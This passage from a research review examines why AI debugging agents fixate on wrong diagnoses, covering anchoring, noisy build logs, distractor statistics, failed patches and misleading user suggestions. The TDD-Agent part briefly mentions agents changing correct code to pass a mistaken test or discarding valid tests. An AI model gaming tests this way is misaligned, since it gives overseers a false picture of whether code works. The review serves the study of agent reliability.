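Most of the runs without a late recovery were successes, so the 21% figure makes agents look more rigid than they are. A more useful figure would be the share of agents that recovered after starting in the wrong place. If all 44 unsuccessful runs started in the wrong place, nine of 53 agents recovered, or 17%. The share would be higher if some of the unsuccessful agents started in the right file and went wrong later.

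In the 17 unsuccessful late recoveries, the agents moved on from their first files and still got the wrong answer, so a willingness to look elsewhere is not enough. The measure also doesn't capture why an agent opens a file. An agent may open two files just to orient itself, without believing that either contains the bug.

Some of the unsuccessful agents may never have seen evidence against their diagnosis. They had instructions to avoid long integration tests, and failures in distributed systems are often hard to reproduce. An agent could read code, build a coherent explanation and submit it without running a test that would prove it wrong. A wrong diagnosis reached this way isn't misdiagnosis fixation, because the agent had no contrary evidence to ignore.

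### Anchoring and wrong answers in cloud failures

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) studied how models reason when working out which component of a cloud system failed and how it failed. Each model received a list of alerts about a fault and had to propose three possible causes. In some runs, the model used tools to explore a map of the system, while in others it got the whole map at once and answered directly. The researchers did 48,000 runs with six open models, ranging from 3 billion to 104 billion parameters, on faults in two test systems.

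Even the best model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, included the correct component and type of fault among its three answers in at most 36% of cases on one system and 9% on the other.

The researchers read samples of the output and drew up a list of 16 reasoning failures. Four of them turned out to be the clearest predictors of a wrong answer:

- Anchoring: the model fixes on one hypothesis early and fails to explore reasonable alternatives.
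- Failure to update belief: the model keeps a claim after later evidence contradicts it. In one example, it blames a cache for discarding data, then sees that the cache is working normally, and still blames it in the final answer.
- Stalled repetition: the model repeats its plans or deliberations without making progress.
- Arbitrary evidence selection: the model concentrates on some alerts for no good reason, for instance by investigating one server when another had the same alerts earlier.

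Anchoring is easy to confuse with failing to update. Anchoring generally means giving too much weight to the first evidence or explanation encountered. A model that anchors may never look for evidence against its diagnosis, while a model that fails to update has already seen such evidence. Only failing to update counts as misdiagnosis fixation. The term "anchoring" comes from research on people, whose errors a later section compares with those of agents.

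To measure the link with wrong answers, Riddell and colleagues compared the share of correct answers in runs with a given failure, p₁, with the share in runs without it, p₀:

risk difference = p₁ − p₀

relative risk = p₁ / p₀

For each of the four failures, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower when the failure was present, and correct answers were at least 45% less likely. For example, a model that was right in 36% of runs without anchoring would be right in fewer than 20% of runs with it.

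These are correlations, and anchoring may not have caused the wrong answers. A hard fault could make a model both run out of alternatives and answer wrongly. Weak models may also make every kind of mistake more often. Llama 3.2, the smallest model, anchored often, but so did Command R+, the largest.

The labels also have limits. GPT-5 assigned them to 3,073 runs, using instructions that included the true cause of each fault. Knowing the cause may have made GPT-5 more likely to find flaws in the reasoning behind wrong answers, although the instructions warned against marking a failure just because the answer was wrong. Two of the researchers checked the labels and agreement was high (a kappa of 0.92), but they checked only 30 runs.

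These correlations can be misleading. Models sometimes blamed the component that reported a problem instead of the one that caused it, much as the agent did in sympy-12420, yet runs with this failure were more likely to contain a correct answer. The researchers attribute this to their scoring, which counted a run as correct if any of its three hypotheses was right and as flawed if any showed the failure. A model with one good hypothesis often added two poor ones, so the same run could be counted as both correct and flawed.

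Riddell and colleagues also removed some of the evidence, which is a better test of whether a clue steers the diagnosis. Without the alerts from traces, which record calls between services, the models often did better, with the share of correct hypotheses rising by up to about seven percentage points. The researchers noticed that models tended to concentrate on the calls and overlook other connections, such as two services running on the same machine. This fits the idea that a prominent clue narrows the search, but the trace alerts were also numerous and noisy, so some of the improvement may have come from having less to read. Without the alerts based on system measurements, however, the models were worse at finding the faulty component.

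All six were open models that a company could run on its own machines, and all are well behind today's frontier models. They received alerts and a map of the system instead of source code. The results are good evidence that anchoring and wrong answers occur together in this setting, but weak evidence of how often a current debugging agent anchors.

### Measuring commitment inside the model

A trajectory shows what an agent wrote, but the model may have settled on an approach before its writing reveals this. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for signs of commitment in the model's hidden states, which are lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. In the main model they studied, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, each list has 8,192 numbers.

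They gave the agent the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choices, and recorded the hidden state at the end of a fixed step in each run. They then compared the runs in pairs:

similarity = the average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs i and j

Here hᵢ is the hidden state in run i, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two hidden states, treated as vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. High similarity means the runs have reached similar internal states by that step. Mehta and Datta call this "representational commitment". They reserve "premature commitment" for when an agent settles so early that it shuts out a useful correction.

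Mehta and Datta tested the measure on 100 questions from HotpotQA, many of which require an agent to combine facts from several documents. At the fourth step, higher similarity was associated with less variation in the length of the complete runs (r = −0.35). This correlation is modest, with similarity accounting for about 12% of the variation between questions. They found the same pattern in two other models on the same questions, and a stronger one on a second set of questions.

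The researchers used the measure on partial runs to build a monitor that helps predict whether an agent will behave consistently on a question. With three partial runs per question, the monitor ranked a question with stable behaviour above one with variable behaviour about 81% of the time. A developer could use a monitor like this to decide which problems need more attempts or more evidence.

Similarity is much less useful for finding wrong diagnoses. Questions that the agent consistently got wrong had an average similarity of 0.932, compared with 0.903 for those it usually got right, and the difference was not statistically significant. On hard questions, similarity was almost uncorrelated with how much the runs varied (r = −0.02).

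Much of the similarity seems to come from the documents the agent read. When runs retrieved similar text, their hidden states and behaviour were similar. Text overlap predicted consistent behaviour better than the hidden states did (r = −0.63), and once the researchers controlled for it, the hidden states did not significantly improve the prediction. A report that sends every run to the same wrong directory could therefore produce high similarity. A developer could use high similarity to tell that the agent had settled on a cause, but not whether that cause was correct.

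Mehta and Datta also told the agent, after a few steps, to choose a strategy and stick to it. Its behaviour varied 28% less than after a neutral instruction of the same length. It varied 15% less than the ordinary agent's, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy did not improve, and the agent still gave wrong answers to all four questions that the ordinary agent consistently got wrong.

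The measure compares separate runs, so it can't show whether an agent keeps or changes a belief during a single run. It also requires access to the model's internal states, which most commercial APIs don't provide. Mehta and Datta have not tested it on code. They also did not observe any agent rejecting a correction, so it remains unknown whether an agent's internal states differ when it ignores evidence against its diagnosis.

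## Do long and noisy logs make misdiagnosis worse?

Long, noisy logs make faults harder to diagnose, though the evidence is stronger for noise than for length. Length alone may weaken the model's reasoning, even if the extra text is harmless. A log may also contain distractors, which resemble the relevant evidence but have no bearing on the fault. A third possibility is that working through a log takes many steps that depend on each other, so one early error makes the later steps wrong. Longer logs usually contain more distractors and require more steps, and most of the research that separates these effects uses tasks other than debugging.

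### Length and competing text

An early study, *Lost in the Middle* (2023) by Nelson Liu and colleagues, showed that models make poorer use of information in the middle of a long input than at the beginning or end. A model would therefore be more likely to overlook a crash message halfway through a build log. A longer input also contains more text that could distract the model, so later researchers tried to separate the effects of length and content.

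Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, padded short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming with irrelevant text, placed between the facts at the start and the question at the end. In a separate check, Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word at a length of 30,000 tokens. Yet its accuracy on these problems fell by 24.2%, which suggests that it often failed to use facts it could find.

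To rule out distraction, the researchers then masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question, which were 30,000 positions apart. Llama and Mistral, another small open model, still lost at least 7.9 percentage points on every task, and Llama lost 50 points on the programming problems. Larger commercial models lost less. With blank space as filler, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task.

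Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, reached a different conclusion with a simpler task. Each input contained one sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the river's code. Liu kept the input length and the sentence's position fixed and changed only the surrounding text. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model.

| Text around the evidence | Length in tokens | Accuracy |
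|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence | 32,000 | 96% to 99% |
| The same text, masked | 32,000 | 48% to 54% |
| Sentences of the same form, giving codes for random nouns | 8,000 to 32,000 | 11% to 21% |

Neutral text did almost no harm, and sentences that shared only the format made little difference. Most of the damage came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models in the study scored 97% to 100% when there was no such sentence and 25% to 52% when there was at least one.

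The figures for rival codes probably overstate the effect of distraction. As Liu describes the task, nothing marks the original sentence as correct, so even a perfect reader would have to guess between two codes for the river. At 32,000 tokens, the input contained about 50 rivals on average. The result for neutral text is more informative because the correct answer was unambiguous.

A debugging agent's context can contain conflicting versions of the same fact, although the order of events usually shows which is current. Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found in *CORVUS* that 26% of Claude Sonnet 4's file reads repeated an earlier read. Each read adds another copy of the file to the context, and the older copy is out of date if the agent has since edited the file. Agents sometimes tried to replace text that no longer existed. When the researchers kept only the current copy of each file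 in the context, the agents used 9% to 50% fewer input tokens but solved about as many tasks, which suggests that outdated copies waste effort more than they prevent solutions.

Liu's masked condition also casts doubt on the result from Du and colleagues. Qwen2.5-1.5B retrieved the code almost perfectly when it could see the neutral text, but did much worse when that text was masked. Masking leaves a long gap between positions, which models don't encounter in training, so the gap may cause some of the loss. Blank space also lowered the model's accuracy more than neutral text did. On multiple-choice questions padded to 4,096 tokens, the model scored 57.5% with neutral text and 36.0% with blank space, compared with 59.1% with no filler.

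Length may still harm reasoning. In Liu's retrieval task the model only had to copy a number, whereas Du and colleagues' tasks required it to calculate, choose an answer or write code. Liu did not test visible neutral text on the multiple-choice questions beyond 4,096 tokens. Diagnosis requires both retrieval and reasoning, since an agent has to find the relevant line and then work out what it implies. The main results on both sides also come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, which are much weaker than those in today's leading debugging agents.

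### Why more lines produce better false matches

There is a statistical reason to expect trouble from distractors. Suppose a model gives each line of a log a score for how well it seems to explain the failure. The scores of irrelevant lines vary by chance. To stand out, the relevant line has to beat the highest of these scores, and the highest tends to rise as the log gets longer. If N irrelevant lines have independent scores from a normal distribution, then roughly:

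highest irrelevant score ≈ √(2 ln N) standard deviations above their mean

This approximation gives about 3.0 standard deviations for 100 lines and 4.3 for 10,000, both higher than the exact mean. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a more accurate formula, which yields about 2.5 and 3.9.

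A longer log can make a weak clue much harder to pick out. If the relevant line scores 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, the chance that at least one irrelevant line scores higher is about 2% with 100 lines and 90% with 10,000. Length matters much less for a strong clue, because the highest score among irrelevant lines rises slowly as the log grows. If the relevant line scores six standard deviations above the mean, an irrelevant line would outscore it in only about one in 100,000 logs of 10,000 lines.

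Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, apply this argument to attention, the mechanism a model uses to weigh different parts of its context. In simplified form, the evidence receives this share:

attention on the evidence = exp(s) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(zᵢ))

Here s is the evidence's score and zᵢ is the score of distractor i. Every distractor adds to the denominator, and a single very high score can dominate it. If the evidence's score is capped, its share eventually becomes too small as distractors accumulate. To keep accuracy up, the evidence's advantage must grow roughly in proportion to √(2 ln N).

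Liu found some support for this account by measuring attention inside the models. The share of attention on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the models lost on the right answer, while length explained 2% to 8%. Liu did not alter the attention directly, so the measurements don't prove that attention caused the errors.

The argument from Ghaffari and colleagues rests on strong assumptions. It describes a single retrieval step with one decisive piece of evidence, while a real model has many layers and can check its initial answer. N counts only the distractors that compete seriously with the evidence, not every line in the file.

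Log lines are not independent either, since programs print many of them from the same templates. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random networks, points out that for large N, the expected highest score is greatest when the scores are independent. In *Beyond Multiplicity Correction*, Park (2026) concludes that making a fixed number of distractors more alike tends to reduce their combined attention weight, while adding more copies of a distractor increases it. So 10,000 lines from 50 templates should distract a model less than 10,000 unrelated lines, but a warning that appears 1,000 times will still draw more attention than one that appears once.

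Ghaffari and colleagues also tested how similar-looking records affect models' accuracy. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 about 20,000 tokens containing 300 records, only one of which answered the question. Both models were always right when the other records were unrelated. When the other records had the same format but described different people or things, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%, though only Claude's drop was statistically significant. Similar names lowered accuracy much less.

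This is cleaner evidence of distraction than the rival river codes, because each question had one right answer. It also suggests that a shared format can matter, although Liu found that it hardly did in inputs about a tenth as long. Log lines often share a format, so the result may carry over to debugging. In another test, GPT-4o had to find a fact among sentences from a novel and several decoys. It was right in all ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in eight of ten at each of the longer lengths (300, 500 and 1,000 sentences). Ten trials per length are too few to show how accuracy changes with length, but every wrong answer was one of the decoys.

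### The number of steps

An agent usually works through a long log in several steps, each of which depends on the ones before. If every step succeeds independently with probability r, the chance that all H steps succeed is:

P(success) = rᴴ

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete four steps in a row 81% of the time and 16 in a row 44% of the time.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length. Nine models had to track account balances, follow a variable through a series of assignments or make a series of edits to a short string, with 2 to 32 operations per task. In the natural condition, the model received one instruction per turn and kept the full history. In the compressed condition, the instructions and number of turns were the same, but the model saw only the recent history and a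 carried-over state. In the third condition, the model received all the instructions in a single prompt.

Mittal measured how quickly the odds of success fell each time the number of operations doubled:

| Condition | Change in log-odds per doubling | Approximate fall in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −0.44 | 36% |
| Compressed | −0.69 | 50% |
| Single prompt | −0.40 | 33% |

Compressing the context made the decline steeper, and putting everything in one prompt did not significantly change its slope. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline. But compression is a poor test of length because it also removed the model's record of its earlier work, which these tasks depend on. Even the longest task had only 32 short operations, so its context was probably much shorter than a typical build log.

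The evidence that errors accumulate is stronger. On a fourth task, the models had to follow a hidden chain by making one tool call after another. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded over four links, but only 27% of the time over 16. The simple formula may even overestimate success, because average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. The models were old and included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so a current agent would probably get further before failing.

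*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang et al., 2026) studied a more realistic task, in which four large open models answered research questions that could take dozens of searches. Confident wrong answers were more common in short runs. As runs grew longer, the models increasingly gave up or gave wrong answers that they marked as uncertain, and this began long before the context was full. If debugging agents behave the same way, a long trajectory may lead them to abandon a diagnosis more often than to fixate on one.

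Part of this change may reflect difficulty, since hard questions, like hard bugs, take longer. In the same study, another model marked the steps in which the agent was making no progress. For GLM-4.7, one of the models examined closely, among runs of similar length, those with a larger share of these steps were generally more likely to end inconclusively. Among runs with a similar share, longer ones were also generally more likely to end this way. These are correlations, but they suggest that both the length of the history and the failures in it matter.

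Shortening the context helped here, unlike in Mittal's experiment. An agent can often safely discard old search results, but not a running balance it still needs. The agents also made many more searches with the shortened context, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Tests on build logs

Apart from the work on stale file copies, this evidence comes from secret codes, exam questions, artificial records and web searches, so applying it to debugging is an inference. There are also tests on real software logs, but they usually change length and content together.

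*LogDx-CI* (Oin, 2026) uses logs from 35 real failures in continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of code changes. The median log had about 5,000 lines, and the longest had more than 200,000. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini each had to diagnose the failures from the full logs and from several shortened versions. Models scored higher for naming the right kind of failure, the relevant files and the key evidence, and lower for making false claims. Oin also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent that could search the original log for up to five turns.

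| What the model received | Average tokens | Score from one reading | Confidently wrong in one reading | Score as an agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | 275,248 | 0.353 | 0% | 0.688 |
| Last 200 lines | 6,108 | 0.614 | 1.9% | 0.710 |
| Best filter | 19,844 | 0.670 | 0% | 0.747 |
| Very short extract | 810 | 0.249 | 13.3% | 0.689 |

The best filter keeps lines that match common failure messages, along with a few lines around them. If the result is longer than 120,000 tokens, it uses a shorter extract instead. Models scored almost twice as high with this filter as with the full log.

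However, the full log did not lead to confident misdiagnoses. The two Claude models tended to give no diagnosis at all when the input exceeded about 120,000 tokens, which helps explain the low score. The 810-token extract led to confident errors in about one case in eight. A model given too little of a log may therefore be more likely to settle on a wrong cause than one given too much.

Tools nearly closed the gap, because the agent could look up what was missing. The agent averaged 2.6 tool calls when it started from the very short extract and about one when it started from the best filter's output. Debugging agents usually have such tools, so a poor extract would harm them less than the scores from a single reading suggest. But tools help only if the agent searches for the right thing, as the failed log search in ZooKeeper-3769 showed.

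Noise can also make a keyword filter ineffective. In one 31,000-line log from the Rust compiler's tests, words such as "error" and "failed" appeared throughout the routine progress messages, so a filter that looked for them still returned 161,000 tokens. The exact scores are provisional because Oin chose the 120,000-token cutoff using the same 35 logs, and the answer key is a draft by Claude Opus 4.7 that one person checked.

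Many build logs are short enough to stay under that cutoff. In the dataset behind *LogSage* (2025), most ran from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. *LogSieve* (2026) removed about 40% of the tokens from build logs, and a model still assigned the same failure type as it had with the full log in 16 of 20 cases. This suggests that much of a log is unnecessary, but the answers from the full logs may have been wrong.

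### Tests on telemetry

Telemetry, the measurements and logs that a running system produces, can be far too large for a model to read. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) uses OpenRCA, a benchmark of failures in systems made up of many small services, where half an hour of data came to about 2 gigabytes. Diagnostic tools therefore select readings and log lines that look abnormal, and the model reasons from those.

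Log selection can fill the context with distractors. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, applied a standard selection method to periods when a banking system in OpenRCA had no fault. Java programs regularly free unused memory, and each time they write a log line containing "Allocation Failure". The method searched for words like "failure", so it flagged these routine lines in 82% to 87% of the fault-free periods.

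During real incidents, the faulty component was among the candidates 99% of the time but had the highest abnormality score only 8% of the time. This resembles the problem of the best false match, although the false alarms here were regular events rather than chance extremes. For one memory reading, the method raised a false alarm in 97% of fault-free periods because it compared the reading with only the previous five minutes. Comparing it with the whole fault-free record reduced the rate to 4%.

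Lee and colleagues then read 640 diagnoses by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In 76% of them, the model justified its choice by a high abnormality score, and in 68% it contradicted its own analysis of how the fault had spread. In one incident, the fault was in a component called IG02. The model identified several flagged servers as downstream of IG02, which meant their problems might be symptoms, but it still named one of those servers as the cause because of its abnormality score.

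Stronger models also did badly with this selection method. Across three OpenRCA datasets, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got every requested detail right in about 10.5% of incidents, compared with less than 4% for the small models. Those details could include the component, fault type and time, and a partly correct diagnosis scored nothing. Riddell and colleagues reported that trace alerts often distract models, which is further evidence that more telemetry does not always help.

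Gopal and Krishnan gave GPT-5.2 written rules explaining which patterns point to which faults, and kept the selected readings the same, including their noise. The number of incidents it solved completely rose from 11 (14.10%) to 28 (35.90%). The rules came from failures with known answers on a closely related system, so a team facing a new system would not have them. But the experiment shows that the model often had enough evidence for a correct diagnosis and didn't know which parts of it to ignore.

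## Why does a failed fix not change the agent's mind?

A failed fix can mean that the diagnosis is wrong or that the agent wrote a bad patch for the right diagnosis, so it is reasonable to persist for a while. But agents often persist longer than the evidence justifies. In experiments, part of this excess persistence came from material already in the context, such as a misleading first document, a record of fruitless work or an earlier wrong answer. Most of these experiments used tasks other than debugging.

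### What a failed patch shows

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a failure should lower an agent's confidence. Suppose an agent is 70% confident in its diagnosis. Suppose also that a patch fails 50% of the time if the diagnosis is right and 98% of the time if it is wrong. After one failure:

P(right | failure) = (0.70 × 0.50) / (0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.98) ≈ 0.54

If the agent then tries a genuinely different patch, 0.54 replaces 0.70 in the formula and 0.46 replaces 0.30. Confidence falls to about 38% after a second independent failure and 24% after a third. Trying another patch after one failure is therefore sensible, since the diagnosis is still more likely right than wrong. Even at 38%, the diagnosis may be the most likely explanation if the other 62% is spread over several alternatives.

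The agent learns much less from near-identical patches. If the second patch differs from the first only in a variable name, it will almost certainly fail too, whatever the cause of the bug. Suppose the first patch has failed, and each near-copy has a 95% chance of failing if the diagnosis is right and a 98% chance if it is wrong. After three failures, confidence would still be about 53%. The agent would be right to keep its diagnosis on that evidence, but near-identical patches are a poor way to test it. The agent would learn more from trying a different kind of fix or checking the diagnosis directly, for instance by printing the value it believes is wrong.

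The 50% failure rate is only an illustration. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), where agents have to find bugs by using a program and then repair them, 43.8% of runs reached the root cause and 41.0% passed the test for the bug, so about 94% of the runs that found the cause ended with a working fix. If a patch for the right diagnosis failed only 6% of the time, one failure would cut confidence in a diagnosis from 70% to about 13%. However, these are final results, and an agent may have tried several patches before one worked.

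A fix can fail for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. For example, SWE-agent rejected some of GPT-4's edits to Django because of syntax errors, and those rejections gave no evidence about the cause of the bug. The test may also be wrong. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), a model writes both the code and the tests, so either could be at fault when a test fails. The agent may change correct code to pass a mistaken test, or discard a valid test and keep faulty code.

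### Small changes to a failed approach

Current models often respond to a failure by adjusting the details of their approach. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models control a simulated robot arm in tasks where a hidden obstacle defeats the obvious approach. In one task, the agent has to stack four boxes, one of them an empty carton that collapses under weight. In 15 of 17 cases, the attempt after a collapse ended in another collapse. In another task, agents that had failed by sliding out the weighted end of a card did the same again in 10 of 11 cases. They typically changed the movement speed or shifted the position slightly.

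The agents were usually capable of the right action. Xie and colleagues gave new agents the record of a failed attempt and had them retry the task. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 43% of retries when it knew only that the attempt had failed, and in 93% when it also knew the hidden cause. GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 29% to 71%. In the attempts where these models missed the cause, they blamed a slip in the movement 51% of the time and treated the odd result as a normal part of the scene 33% of the time.

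An agent that blames a failure on its movement keeps its plan and corrects the execution, as a debugging agent does when it blames the patch. The researchers designed the tasks around traps and examined repeated choices in only four of them, so repetition is probably less common in ordinary work.

### Which document comes first

In the experiments above, it is hard to tell whether an agent persists because of its earlier work or because the problem is difficult. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) separated these causes by changing an agent's starting conditions while keeping the problem the same. They tested 10 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions about 1,000 synthetic worlds. Each world consisted of 19 to 29 very short documents about fictional people and organisations, so the models could not rely on memorised facts.

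An agent could run a keyword search, which returned up to three document titles with short excerpts, or open a document to read it in full. A program had generated the documents and labelled each with the answer it supported, so the researchers could see whether an agent's searches returned evidence against a wrong answer, whether the agent opened that evidence, and what it finally answered.

The first experiment tested anchoring. In one world, the question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. One document named Ines Ashdown, the correct answer, and another named Maren Morrow. The first search returned both, along with an irrelevant document, and only the order of the two names changed. The agent could make three tool calls in total. Xiao and Yu measured:

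anchoring effect = P(gives the wrong name | misleading document first) − P(gives the wrong name | correct document first)

The effect ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 points for MiniMax M2.5. It was 26 points for Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers detected it in nine of the ten models. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty responses for them to determine even the direction of the effect.

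When the agents instead received all the relevant documents in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. But that task was easier, because three documents supported the right answer and two supported the wrong one. In the search version, the first page had one document supporting each answer, and agents had little chance to find more with three calls. Some of the effect may therefore come from agents using position to break a tie. Models could also decline to choose, and GLM-5 did so in 89% of its trials, which helps explain why order had only a small effect on it.

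When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 gave the wrong name in none of the 58 trials where it opened the correct document and in 43% of the trials where it didn't. Its errors came from not reading the contrary evidence. MiniMax M2.5 usually read that evidence and still answered wrongly, giving the wrong name in 66% of the trials where it had opened the correct document.

### A history of dead ends

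The second experiment is closer to the situation after a failed fix. Xiao and Yu placed a record of ten earlier searches in the agent's context, all following a lead that could not reach the answer. In one world, the agent had to name the organisation founded by the curator of an event. The earlier searches had looked into the event's organising committee, but the curator belonged to a visiting delegation. The agent then had 12 tool calls of its own. Xiao and Yu counted it as switching strategy if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive route.

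A long history might discourage switching simply because it is long. The researchers therefore also tested agents with no history and with a neutral history, which had ten searches of the same form and nearly the same length but followed no lead. This let them divide the drop in switching into two parts:

total drop = (no history − neutral history) + (neutral history − dead-end history)

Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of trials with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead-end history. Of the 76.5-point drop, 13 points came from having a history at all and 63.5 from the dead end.

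Seven other models always switched after a neutral history but switched 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less often after a dead end. MiniMax M2.5 was unaffected, and Fable 5 was not tested because its safety filter blocked the invented histories. All the tested models except Qwen3-Next still usually switched after a dead end, with Opus 5 doing so in 85% of trials.

Xiao and Yu described the same steps either as the agent's own work or as notes from a previous assistant, and no model's rate of switching changed significantly. The effect therefore seems to come from the text in the context rather than from attachment to one's own work, which plays a part in some accounts of sunk cost in people.

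*The Cost of Failure* (2026) used a similar control and found that adding failed actions and their error messages to an agent's history reduced its success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than adding neutral text of the same length. The effect is small, but the setting is more like debugging.

### A wrong suggestion from the user

In the third experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The agent had good reason to reject the suggestion, because firsthand records supported the right answer and only later records supported the wrong one. The agent had eight tool calls. The table shows falls, in percentage points, relative to runs with no suggestion. "Counter-evidence" means documents that support the right answer.

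| Model | Correct answers | Runs in which a search returned counter-evidence | Runs in which the agent opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | None detected | None detected | None detected |

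The two GPT models mostly failed to find the counter-evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna included the suggested name in 79% of its searches, up from 14%, and a keyword search for a name tends to return documents about that name. The attempt at ZooKeeper-3769 failed in much the same way. Qwen3-Next usually found the counter-evidence but often didn't open it.

The last three models that did worse with the suggestion had usually opened the contrary evidence. MiniMax M2.5 gave the suggested answer in 45% of the runs where it had opened that evidence, up from 23% without the suggestion. For GLM-5, the share rose from 1% to 25%. A program that only checks whether an agent has read the relevant file would miss these errors.

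### Instructions to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu then tried two instructions on six of the models, again with the wrong suggestion in place. One told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The other told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table shows the change in percentage points from runs without either instruction.

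| Model | Search for contrary evidence: opened it | Search for contrary evidence: correct answers | Read both sides: opened counter-evidence | Read both sides: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
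| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The instruction to search for contrary evidence recovered almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's loss. The other instruction helped less, perhaps because an agent that searches only for the suggested name may see only one candidate.

Opening more counter-evidence did not always improve accuracy. MiniMax M2.5 opened more of it and became less accurate. GLM-5 already opened it in most runs, and its accuracy rose by 30.1 points with hardly any change in what it read. Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory and don't explain why the same instruction helped one model and harmed another.

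### From search to debugging

The experiments show that starting conditions can cause agents to persist with a wrong answer, but the effects may be much larger or smaller in debugging. The documents had a median length of 17 to 18 words, and the agents searched them with a simple keyword tool. The evidence against a wrong answer was a statement in another document. A debugging agent can run the code, and a failing test should be harder to dismiss than a conflicting document.

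The dead-end histories also contained no failed fixes, only searches that led nowhere, with no message that the approach had failed. A clear failure might make an agent more likely to switch approaches, although the robot experiments suggest that an agent can detect that it has failed and still repeat its main mistake.

The results for wrong suggestions apply most directly to misleading bug reports, such as the one for scikit-learn-25102. An agent may follow a suggestion because it trusts the user, which is often useful because correct suggestions raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points. Xiao and Yu also asked agents to state their own hypothesis before searching. This produced a detectable change in only one model, GLM-5, which became more accurate. But an agent may abandon a guess about a fictional world more easily than a diagnosis based on an hour of reading code, because the guess has little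 evidence to support it.

### Earlier wrong answers

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reported that models tend to answer before they have all the information and then rely too heavily on their incorrect attempts. Later researchers tested this by editing the models' earlier replies.

In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about videos and revealed the clues one turn at a time. Models often replied before they had all the clues. Deleting those replies before the final answer raised accuracy by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points in the six models tested this way. Planting a wrong answer in the history lowered accuracy by 2.2 points for GPT-4.1 and by as much as 28.9 points for small open models. The video remained in the context throughout, so the models could have checked the planted answer against it.

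In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) tested whether a model's earlier answer makes it resist correction. Ni took multiple-choice questions that Qwen3.5-27B had answered wrongly and added a sentence in which another participant gave the right answer. The model corrected itself 80% of the time when its earlier answer was absent from the context, but only 23% of the time when its earlier reasoning and answer were present. Some resistance was sensible because the added sentence gave no reasons. Earlier reasoning also made the model less likely to abandon a correct answer when given wrong advice, whether Ni presented that reasoning as the model's own or someone else's. This agrees with Xiao and Yu's finding on ownership and suggests that a wrong diagnosis in another agent's notes could be as hard to correct as the agent's own.

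A model may also acknowledge a correction without acting on it. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), models acknowledged 93.5% of corrections in coding tasks but revised their work in only 86.4% of cases. A change in an agent's code is therefore stronger evidence that it has changed its mind than its saying so.

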